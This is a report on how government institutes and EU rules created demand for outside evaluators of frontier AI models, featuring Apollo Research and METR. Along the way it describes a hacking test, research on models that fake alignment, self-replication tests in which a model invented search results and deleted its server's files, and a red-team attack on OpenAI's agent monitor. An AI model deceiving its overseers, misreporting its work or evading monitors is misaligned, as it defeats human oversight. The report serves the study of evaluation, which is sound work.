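# Government demand for third-party evaluators of frontier AI models, 2023–2025, and how far it drew new organizations into the work

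## Third-party evaluators, the safety institutes and the forms government demand took

A third-party evaluator is an organization outside government that tests AI models it did not build. Some are charities and others are companies. They care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which come from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

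In 2023 there were few third-party evaluators of frontier AI models. That year the United Kingdom and the United States each founded a government institute to test them, and in 2024 the European Union adopted a law that obliges developers to evaluate their most capable models. More evaluators appeared over the same period, but government demand was not necessarily the cause. Philanthropists and AI companies were also paying for this kind of work, and some of the evaluators existed before governments became involved.

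### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined person can get it to do. The capture-the-flag task, which evaluators borrowed from hacking competitions, is a good example because its scoring is simple.

The tester builds a small computer network, seals it off from the internet and plants a flaw in it, such as a website login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the site's database. The tester hides a file behind the form containing a random string of characters, the "flag", then connects the model to a program that lets it type commands and read the results, and tells it to find the flag. A capable model scans the network, finds the form, types a fragment of database code where a name should go, gets an administrator's password back, logs in and reads the file. It passes if the string it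 submits matches the flag.

Most of the work is in running repeated trials, building tasks and interpreting the results. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the tester runs each task many times and reports the share of successes. A single task reveals little, so evaluators build whole sets of them, from beginners' exercises to problems that would take a professional days, and time human experts for comparison. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have refused because of its safety training, the connecting program may have worked poorly, or the tester may have stopped the attempt too early. Evaluators therefore want access that ordinary customers don't get, such as access before release and to a version of the model without its safeguards.

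Hacking is one of several subjects that evaluators test. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to evaluate weapons-related and other dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Testing biological knowledge requires biologists and testing persuasion requires human subjects, so an organization that is good at one kind of test may be useless at another.

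A developer knows its model best and has full access to it, but it also has a product to sell. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British body that preceded the institute, warned in its first progress report that without a neutral third party the companies would be "marking their own homework". The Taskforce counted itself among such third parties, though the term usually excludes governments. A government body can draw on secret information, and the UK government argued that only governments can test for national security risks because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A third-party evaluator has neither the developer's access nor the state's secrets, but it can offer expertise and some independence from developers and governments, provided that it is given access and funding.

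In November 2023, the UK government said that only a small number of private organizations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Most evaluation took place inside the leading companies, and no outsider could verify the results.

### The UK institute, the US institute and the AI Office

The UK institute began as a taskforce with broader aims. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* directed the money to computing infrastructure and public service procurement, with safety as one aim among several. It did not promise prospective founders a market for model testing. The investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June and found only one frontier AI researcher in the responsible department. By 7 September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and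 its mission centered on evaluation. On 2 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the evaluation work moved to the institute, while the department kept the taskforce's other aims, public-sector uses of AI and national capability.

The founding paper gave the institute no legal powers. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or have a say over releases, so its access to models depended on the companies' consent. Nine companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before and after release. Hogarth (2024) reports in *AI Safety Institute* that such testing had begun by February 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security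 Institute. The OECD dates the change to January and describes a wider remit that includes AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the center of government.

According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute on 1 November 2023, while visiting Britain. The Department of Commerce (2023) placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency, to carry out duties that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the department that week. Its job was to develop testing standards, evaluate advanced models and give researchers places to test them. Like its British counterpart, it relied on developers' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August 2024 that Anthropic and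 OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the US institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it continued testing models. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI the task of making voluntary agreements with "AI developers and evaluators", so its official role still included working with outside evaluators, though with no promise of funding. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion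 among federal agencies*). The body now appears on its NIST website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That leaves little money for evaluations or other services from outside organizations.

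The newest American arrangements do not obviously make more room for third parties. Executive order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified government process for measuring the hacking abilities of frontier models, and asks developers of models that cross its threshold for up to 30 days of early access. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this lack of outside validation. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers that already work for the Department of Defense, a step that would do very little for new organizations. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*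 (2026).

Unlike the two institutes, the AI Office is a regulator. The European Commission created it in January 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act's strictest duties for these models apply to the most capable ones, which it calls "models with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them and reduce their risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Chinese financial journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, and order corrective measures. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

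The AI Office may not have enough staff to do all this. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small has a reason to want outside help. On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

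The EU's AI Omnibus package amended the Act's timetable. It delayed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still began on the original date.

| Date | Government | Event |
|---|---|---|
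| 24 April 2023 | UK | Announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million |
| 7 September 2023 | UK | Renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce and names its first outside partners |
| 1 November 2023 | US | Announces the AI Safety Institute at NIST |
| 2 November 2023 | UK | Launches the AI Safety Institute |
| January 2024 | EU | Commission creates the AI Office |
| February 2024 | US | Announces a consortium of more than 200 organizations around its institute |
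| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
| 29 August 2024 | US | Announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| February 2025 | UK | Renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US | Renames its institute CAISI |
| July 2025 | EU | Publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
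| May 2026 | US | Announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | US | Executive order 14409 sets up classified testing of hacking abilities |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin |

### Purchased demand, mandated demand and unpaid partnership

"Demand" can mean quite different things to somebody deciding whether to start an organization.

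Purchased demand means that a government pays an outside body for evaluation work, as the UK institute has done through contracts for tests. A contract covers salaries, and other customers can see that a serious buyer found the supplier satisfactory. But the government chooses the subject of the work, and it generally wants evidence that a supplier can deliver before it signs a contract. Purchases may therefore help existing organizations, or established firms in neighboring fields such as cybersecurity, more than founders who have only an idea.

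Mandated demand arises when a rule requires or encourages developers to pay for outside evaluation. The example is the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. It shows developers one way to meet their duties under the Act and, with exceptions, calls for independent outside evaluators of the riskiest models. The customers are the developers, whose budgets are far larger than any safety institute's. A founder can also act on a rule long before it takes effect. Someone who read the Act in 2024 could have set up a company to be ready for 2026. Mandated demand is therefore hard to study, because it may influence founders before any money is spent. It also has an obvious weakness, which is that the company whose model is being judged pays the evaluator.

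In an unpaid partnership, the government gives an evaluator access, standing or a role, but no money. The US institute's consortium is the clearest example. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* offered the consortium's more than 200 members a part in developing testing guidelines, but contained no promise of payment. A young organization with a government's name on its website may find it easier to raise money from a foundation or get a developer to return its calls. An unpaid role could therefore matter a good deal to a founder who has another source of funds, but very little to one who has none.

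Official announcements tend to blur these categories. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute counted 22 partner organizations, and Hogarth named Pattern Labs, Fuzzy Labs and FutureHouse among those helping to build its tests. The Taskforce's earlier list of partners included a security consultancy, several charities and a non-profit whose two founders were joining on secondment. Neither progress report gave a sum of money for any of them, so the number of partners is a poor measure of what the government bought.

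### The question

Whether these organizations would have been founded without government demand is a separate question from whether they would have turned to evaluation without it. A government might draw an existing security firm into testing AI models without causing anyone to found a new organization.

On one account, government demand drew the new evaluators in, because the safety institutes and the EU's rules created customers, access and prestige. On the other, founders saw research that nobody was doing, found philanthropic or private money for it, and were already at work when governments sought help, or would soon have started anyway.

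The Taskforce's first partners, from September 2023, are mixed evidence on whether government demand drew new organizations into the work. ARC Evals, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the Taskforce announced their partnership, which fits the research-gap account. Trail of Bits, an established cybersecurity firm, was starting a new collaboration with the government on frontier AI, which looks more like an effect of demand. But Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer leading that collaboration, had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, while she worked there.

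## The case that government demand drew new organizations in

The Taskforce's first partners already existed when it found them, so their example doesn't show whether government demand caused anyone to found an evaluator. On the view that it did, some people who were still working at universities, AI companies or security firms in 2023 or 2024 would have stayed there if governments had not begun to buy outside testing, write it into rules or endorse it.

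People who argue for government demand mostly say that governments should create it so that evaluators will appear, not that it has already worked. Using their reasoning to explain the new organizations of 2023–2025 is therefore a reconstruction. Most of the steps that would connect a contract notice in London to someone's decision to resign and start an organization are also reconstructed.

### The advocates and their arguments

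The idea is older than the safety institutes. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Governments would license these regulators and hold them to public goals, and the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), says the main purpose is to "attract investment of human and financial capital" into technology for overseeing AI. Its precedent is what happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments made banks report more and stress-test themselves. Banks then wanted software to automate the work, and private suppliers largely provided it. So compulsory demand can build an industry, but the example doesn't show whether new or established firms built this one.

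In Britain, the argument began with the Frontier AI Taskforce's call for a "neutral third party" to develop the tests. The Taskforce counted itself as one, so its argument supports outside testing but not necessarily buying it from other organizations. Still, it invited others to apply to join its first partners, and a founder could reasonably have seen that as an opportunity.

The clearest statement of intent came a year later, in a contract notice from DSIT (2025), the British science department that then housed the UK institute. The department wrote that the institute was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by "contracting a series of partners to help develop evaluations for frontier AI systems". Bidding closed in November 2024, and the department published the notice in January 2025. It had awarded the contract in December to Capgemini, a large consultancy,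 which was to serve as "Strategic Business Partner" for a little over three months. The notice is good evidence that the institute wanted to build a market, but it doesn't show that any new evaluator emerged as a result.

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement from the European think tank interface, called for the EU's Code of Practice to require outside assessment by default. A developer would be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Soder and Oueslati argued that this would create the "necessary certainty for new evaluation organisations to enter the market". They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the Office and member states to fund competitions and grants, so that supply could keep up with demand. The final Code kept more exceptions than they had asked for.

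American officials gave weaker signals. In March 2024, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, called for independent audits of high-risk AI systems, which are not the same category as frontier models (NTIA, 2024). In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of the same report, the agency recognized that evaluators might be too few, underfunded or too dependent on the companies that hire them. It favored more federal support, such as research funding, prizes, computing power and help with access to systems. These were recommendations and did not themselves provide money that founders could use to pay staff.

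The most developed recent case comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that tries to "envision, enable, and incentivize" audits of frontier AI companies. Besides testing models, auditors would check a company's security and internal decisions, with access to confidential information. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

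In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) don't expect commercial pressure alone to get developers to accept audits. Some developers care little about selling to businesses, or even about releasing products, so customers have no leverage over them. Others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. The paper proposes that governments refuse to buy AI for sensitive uses, such as health and defense, from developers that have not passed an audit. The government would be buying AI rather than evaluations, and developers would have to find and pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues think this could speed the growth of the auditing market. They also see legal mandates as a hedge in case commercial pressure is too weak, but warn that mandates could burden developers for little benefit.

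An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws generally require companies to have some safety policy without specifying much of what it must contain. In the Lawfare interview *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of two American state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A mandate to hire an auditor who can only confirm that a policy exists would create some business, but it would give founders little reason to build a serious testing organization.

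AVERI's case doesn't fit the events of 2023–2025 well. If demand still needed strengthening in 2026, it was presumably weak in the three years before, when the new evaluators were appearing. AVERI also doesn't audit anyone, and the funders Kahn lists are foundations, private investors and an insurance company, not governments. Still, even weak demand can matter a great deal to an organization that is almost able to start.

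### How demand could reach a founder

A government can influence a founder through contract income, the expectation of future mandates, standing with funders and developers, and access to models. Advocates discuss each of these, but the account of how they combine is a reconstruction.

Contract income matters because good testing may cost more than developers will pay for it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem mathematically, using the idea of regulatory markets, which it credits to Clark and Hadfield. In the model, a private regulator can invest in good tests or do the job badly. Developers' fees don't cover the cost of good tests, so a regulator that invests in them loses 1 unit of money, while one that does the job badly catches nothing but breaks even. Without intervention, regulators in the model therefore choose to do the job badly.

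Government money changes this only if the government pays it in the right way. A flat payment goes to good and bad regulators alike, so the bad ones stay ahead by 1. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught can also fail, because developers who see that their regulator is good behave safely, and the regulator then earns no bounties. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe behavior they should have found. When developers behave well only under a good regulator, and the government can spot the misses, any payment above 1 makes good testing more profitable than bad testing.

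The model assumes both the loss of 1 and a government strong enough to force developers to use a regulator. It gives a reason why a market with paying customers might still lack good evaluators. Bova and colleagues left open whether start-ups would fill the gap, asking whether staff would leave AI companies to found them or existing institutions would divide the market among themselves.

Expected mandates give evaluators a reason to start early, because building tests and hiring specialists takes time. Soder and Oueslati's proposal would have made early entry particularly attractive, because a developer could claim the exemption only while it could find no qualified assessor. A new evaluator would therefore have helped to create demand for its own services by entering the market.

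The effect on an evaluator's **standing** is harder to measure. A foundation or an investor often can't judge whether a team is good at testing models, but can see that a government uses its work. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, helped the UK institute build tests. *Partnering with Irregular*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's announcement of its investment, mentions that the UK government and Anthropic both use the company's SOLVE framework for assessing risks. Sequoia was promoting a company it had just backed, and it also cited Irregular's appearances in developers' published safety reports and revenue already in the millions. The government's name evidently helped the pitch, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the investment depended on it.

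Access to models may be what a small evaluator lacks most. The best-documented case is Apollo Research, a London organization that set out in 2023 to test whether models deceive people. Its funding request from that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, won a grant from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He worried that such a small lab would struggle to get access to the best models, and that its staff might do more good inside a large AI company. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce could report that leading developers had promised it "deep model access". The promise covered researchers in the Taskforce, so the surest way for a founder to benefit was to join it on secondment, as the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project did. Secondment takes people into government, at least for a while, rather than into a new organization outside it.

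A small contract could give an evaluator a reference that helps it win a grant, and the grant could pay for staff whose results persuade a developer to give the evaluator access to its models. The contract would then have a much larger effect than its dollar value suggests. This version of the case has the least direct evidence, because it requires everyone involved to have acted on the government's endorsement rather than on their own opinion of the team.

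### What it takes to draw a founder in

Government demand "drew in" an organization if the organization started and would not have started without that demand. The definition is about a world that nobody can observe, so it helps to write down the founder's decision in a simple form. A founder enters if

*grants* + *other income* + (*probability of the contract* × *value of the contract*) ≥ *costs*.

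Demand is decisive when the sum reaches the costs with the contract term and falls short without it.

A hypothetical new evaluator would have annual costs of £1.5 million, grants of £1.2 million and no other income, leaving it £0.3 million short. A government contract would bring in £0.4 million. If the contract were certain, income would be £1.6 million and the founder would launch the organization. If the chance of getting it were only 50%, expected income would be £1.4 million and the founder would not. Expected income would cover costs once the chance reached 75%, because 75% of £0.4 million is £0.3 million.

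| Grants | Chance of the £0.4m contract | Expected income | Does the founder enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.2m | None | £1.2m | No |
| £1.2m | 50% | £1.4m | No |
| £1.2m | 75% | £1.5m | Yes, just |
| £1.2m | Certain | £1.6m | Yes |
| £1.45m | None | £1.45m | No |
| £1.45m | 12.5% | £1.5m | Yes, just |
| £1.6m | None | £1.6m | Yes |
| £1.6m | Certain | £2.0m | Yes |

The guaranteed contract provides a quarter of the first evaluator's income and decides whether it exists. If grants were £1.45 million, a contract worth just £50,000 would also decide this, while providing only about 3% of income. An evaluator with £1.6 million in grants would get a fifth of its income from the £0.4 million contract but would have started without it. Whether government money drew an organization in therefore depends on the size of the funding gap, which accounts that list income by source don't show.

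The same calculation can include the standing that a contract brings. Suppose that winning the contract would persuade a foundation to add £0.2 million. The founder with £1.2 million in grants now has a 50% chance of gaining £0.6 million, for an expected gain of £0.3 million. That makes a 50% chance just good enough, which it was not before.

Real founders' decisions are less clear-cut than this. One who goes ahead on a 75% chance faces a 25% chance of being £0.3 million short, and many people would want better odds before leaving a job. Founders can also change their costs. When Apollo announced itself in May 2023, it had enough money to get started, put its first-year funding gap at $1.4 million and planned to hire once it had closed the gap. For an organization like that, an additional contract determines how many people it employs and perhaps how long it survives, but not whether it opens.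 This is a serious problem for the demand-side view, since a founder who can start with a handful of colleagues and grow later rarely has to secure a fixed amount before opening.

### Could founders in 2023 see paid mandates coming?

Expected mandates are the weakest channel in the argument. No mandate existed in mid-2023, so anyone who started an evaluator that year to sell compulsory tests was betting on rules that had not been passed. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, the Code of Practice was two years away, and the UK institute, once established, had no legal powers.

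Apollo Research's documents show that at least one group of founders considered the bet that a market for auditing would develop. Apollo's May 2023 announcement included plans to help policymakers draft auditing regulations, and listed paid auditing among the ways it might earn money. One reader commented that audits would probably be "very lucrative at some point". In its funding request that summer, Apollo predicted "lots of evals organizations popping up" and was considering private investment in case evaluation turned out to be profitable. Another 2023 post, advertising research jobs, mentioned a small policy team whose work included helping to build up AI auditing, which meant Apollo was spending scarce money on a market that didn't exist yet.

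In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an Apollo paper from the same year, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues acknowledged that most of the relevant regulations did not exist, but thought that many proposals had broad support and so "a reasonable probability of being implemented". In October, Apollo Research's *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) urged the Taskforce to fund outsiders through grants and through contracts for well-defined research questions, such as how to test a model's hacking abilities. It also suggested that the Taskforce could one day handle the licensing of "private actors", if licensing became necessary, but did not specify that these would be evaluators. Apollo plainly saw the government as a possible customer, but it had already entered the market when it made these recommendations.

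The passage that best supports this case is in Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (November 2023), which lists the assumptions behind Apollo's strategy. The first is "Regulations demand external, independent audits". Apollo wrote that if the assumptions proved wrong, auditing might not be a good use of talent, or the strategy would have to change significantly. Apollo appears to be acknowledging that its whole enterprise depends on a mandate.

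Apollo's stated reasons were mostly about safety, though. It feared that developers free to choose their own auditors would pick cheap and lenient ones, so it wanted regulators to choose. It also wanted the law to force developers to act on bad results. Apollo did say that a profitable auditing industry could pay for research and that auditors need enough resources to do the work, but it wanted the mandate chiefly to make audits effective. It also warned that auditors have an incentive to lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation, which is a reason to treat any evaluator's support for mandates, including Apollo's, with some care.

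Defenders of the demand-side view can reasonably reply that founders didn't need to be sure of a mandate. In the invented example, an evaluator with £1.45 million in grants needs only a 12.5% chance of the contract, and "a reasonable probability" could well be higher than that. The expected reward also doesn't have to be money. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has more reason to become an auditor if audits may one day have legal force, even if a charity pays their salary throughout. On this reading, governments drew founders in with the prospect of authority, and the entry condition understates governments' influence because it includes only money.

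The reply is more convincing for later founders than for those of 2023. Apollo said in its announcement that its research could be useful even if it never got to audit a leading model, and that ideally philanthropists or the public sector would fund it entirely. In September 2023 one of its founders, writing in a personal capacity, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that new organizations were needed because existing ones were growing too slowly to employ all the available talent. That argument applies whether or not governments ever buy from the new organizations. Apollo is also only one organization, and publishing so much of its thinking doesn't make it typical.

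Founders in 2023 could therefore see regulation coming, but could hardly have budgeted for income from paid mandates. No one could sensibly have put the chance of compulsory, paid work within a year or so at 75%. The prospect of mandates could therefore have swayed only founders who already had nearly enough money, or who cared more about an audit's legal force than about the fee. By 2025 paid mandates were a better bet, because the AI Act was law and its duties had a start date. Even then, evaluators lacked certainty. Four months before the final Code appeared, Soder and Oueslati asked for that certainty and described compulsory outside assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting.

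## The case that research gaps came first

If founders in 2023 could not budget for paid mandates, they had another reason to start. They said that AI models might soon become dangerous and that nobody had a good way to tell. On this view, they built evaluations because the ones they needed didn't exist. They may have hoped that governments would use them, but they would have built them anyway, for AI developers and for each other.

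If research gaps came first, founders would have chosen their questions before a customer asked, spent money on work nobody had ordered, and carried on when nobody paid. The early documents of Apollo Research and ARC Evals mostly fit this description.

### Apollo's bet on deception

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest founding statement. Apollo began with eight researchers and engineers who worried that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims. They thought that detecting such deception was "causally upstream of many potential solutions". Researchers try to make a model safer by changing its training and checking whether its behavior improves. If the model can fake the improvement, they will wrongly conclude that the change worked, and so will everyone who builds on their method. A reliable test for deception would make those checks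 trustworthy. Developers could also use it to find out whether a particular model was deceiving them, and lawmakers would have concrete failures to examine.

Apollo's best argument for auditing was that developers who can catch a deceptive model before it does damage can try again, but without a test they may have to get everything right the first time. Apollo did not expect testing alone to make AI safe.

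The founders divided the work into behavioral tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For the tests, they planned to break deception into parts, such as whether a model has goals, whether it can reason about how to reach them, and whether it understands its own situation. They compared this to finding out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one. In the comments under the announcement, Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo would first test for the parts while giving the model a lot of help, including fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of the behavior. It would then test for deception as a whole, gradually withdraw the help to see whether the deception persisted, and finally study which training methods made it more likely.

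Apollo pursued interpretability as a longer-term project because it expected that a sufficiently capable model would fool every behavioral test, so evaluators would eventually have to examine the model's internals. But it also thought that interpretability was not ready for use on the best models. One of its projects dealt with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron has no single meaning. Apollo was new and still short of money, yet it was putting staff on basic science that it could not yet use in an audit. Probably no government customer in 2023 would have asked for that work.

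Apollo also had to explain why a second evaluator was needed. ARC Evals was testing a wide range of abilities, such as acquiring resources and self-replication, mostly by observing what models did. Apollo planned to concentrate on deception and combine behavioral tests with its own interpretability research. The founders called the two approaches complementary, and added that a second team would be worthwhile even if it did the same work, because its mistakes would be "somewhat uncorrelated" with those of the first. Scientists think about replication in the same way, whereas someone entering a market would usually worry more about a competitor that was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

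Apollo's founders thought they might sell interpretability tools or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) as well as audits, but they wrote in the announcement that trying to maximize profit from such services "introduces obvious perverse incentives". Their preference for "philanthropic or public sources" shows that they were not avoiding government money. They wanted income that didn't depend on pleasing a customer, and a government grant would have served as well as one from a foundation. The passage is good evidence that a market for audits did not draw Apollo into the work, but much weaker evidence about whether the government did.

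### ARC Evals and a job nobody had

ARC Evals grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit run by Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined ARC. She told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that she and Christiano were thinking about what a good AI developer ought to do, and that the work gradually became a separate team. The team left ARC at the end of 2023 as a nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

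In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) told a conference that her team had taken on the project because she thought it should be "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us", and they were trying to make it theirs. They began with autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself to new servers, get money to pay for them and avoid being shut down. Barnes chose this because many of the disasters she could imagine included such a stage, and because a model would probably be able to do it before anything worse.

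Barnes's example shows how primitive the tests were. The team gave an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 a program for running commands and asked it to improve that program by adding a reminder of how much text the model could still take in. The model sensibly delegated the first step, finding the relevant code, to a copy of itself. The copy ran a search, saved an empty result, reported that it had found matches and invented a summary of them. In other runs, the model decided to delete all the files on its own server. Barnes didn't think fine-tuning would fix these failures. But she could now identify the step where the model failed, when a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself.

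On its first website, ARC Evals (later METR) called its evaluations "early-stage, experimental work" and said that it had not yet completed one it considered authoritative. Barnes told Filan that developers tended to ask her group to run an evaluation for them, and that the group would agree to do a bit "as a practice", since its work was "more of research than of us providing a service". AI companies therefore wanted METR's services, but METR was reluctant to provide them. METR also states in *Evaluation reports* that it accepts no payment for the evaluations listed there. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that customers drew it into the field.

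The founders of Transluce, a research lab that builds open tools for inspecting AI systems, also started from a measurement problem. In their launch letter, they wrote of AI systems that "not even experts can reliably predict their behavior once deployed". Immediately afterward, they wrote that the public should have a say in how society decides whether a model is safe to release, and that the tools should reflect publicly agreed practice.

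### What nobody could measure

Evaluators had to build tests for deception and autonomy almost from scratch. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, measure general abilities and aren't designed around a particular danger. Barnes described METR's method as working backward from a disaster. The team imagines how the disaster might happen, lists what a model would have to do, and turns each activity into a repeatable task. Each step loses some realism. For example, a tester can't let a model defraud a real person, so ARC Evals had a researcher receive the model's emails and reply as the victim might.

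Evaluators also had no reliable way to draw out a model's full ability, a task they call elicitation. When ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before its release, it could not fine-tune the model and had no good way to connect it to the internet. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that a person acted as the browser and followed the model's instructions on where to click. The team sometimes corrected the model's mistakes by hand to see whether it would then succeed. After the release, the team watched for abilities it had missed, and the public discovered fewer than the team had forecast. That was reassuring about GPT-4, but Barnes still had no systematic way to rule out that some untried trick would make a model far more capable.

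Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) collected evidence that the problem was general. In one set of experiments, small changes to prompt format changed the accuracy of open models by up to 76 percentage points. Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test with one prompting method and lost to it with another. Such results are another reason not to read much into a model's failure on a test.

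Apollo thought the field lacked, above all, an agreed science. It compared evaluation to aviation, where the pioneers were mainly trying to stay in the air, industry norms developed between about 1920 and 1950, and detailed rules backed by statistics came after 1960. It considered the evaluation of dangerous abilities to be still at the pioneers' stage. In a mature field, evaluators could state what a test measures, how much of a model's possible behavior it covers and how unlikely a bad outcome is.

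Other researchers thought Apollo was overstating how new this work was. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, supported the general message but pointed to the field's history and the danger of "reinventing the wheel". Apollo had itself acknowledged years of work on testing AI systems for bias. The gap was real but fairly narrow. It concerned dangerous abilities in language models, and people who had never thought about catastrophic risk already knew a good deal about measurement.

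### How much of the gap remained

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap*, published in late 2024, defined the gap as the difference between the tests needed to make rigorous statements about safety and the tests that existed. A small team could spend months on one good set of tests, and running them might be only a tenth of the total effort. Apollo gave the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems that evaluators often used as a rough measure of autonomy. Many of the problems were unclear or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand before anyone could trust the results. Apollo had trouble even with its own tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, because there was no established threshold for concern.

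Apollo expected the gap to grow. A model that can do more needs more tests, and a model that can work for hours needs longer tests. Developers would also have more reason to dispute a bad result once that result could delay a product worth billions.

The complaint was widespread outside Apollo. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that evaluators could not yet justify many of the assumptions behind their tests, including that they had drawn out a model's full ability. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play" and asked for proposals to improve them, including from people who wanted to start new organizations. This is a clear example of the research-gap explanation, because a funder identified a missing science and offered founders money to develop it. *Toward an evaluation science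 for generative AI systems*, a paper from March 2025, criticized the practice of rushing out benchmarks that are expected to be obsolete within months.

Evaluators have since closed part of the gap. The UK's AISI can now track models' autonomy over time, a large advance on watching text-davinci-003 invent the results of a search. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate on hour-long software tasks at over 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023. But hard tests have become expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester put the price of a single zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, at $50,000 to $100,000, and said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

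Evaluators also still disagree about when to test. In June 2023 Barnes wanted developers to pass an evaluation before building a much larger model, because using a model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it. Hobbhahn made a similar argument in July 2026, writing that a misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Some of the newest work has therefore moved inside the companies. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

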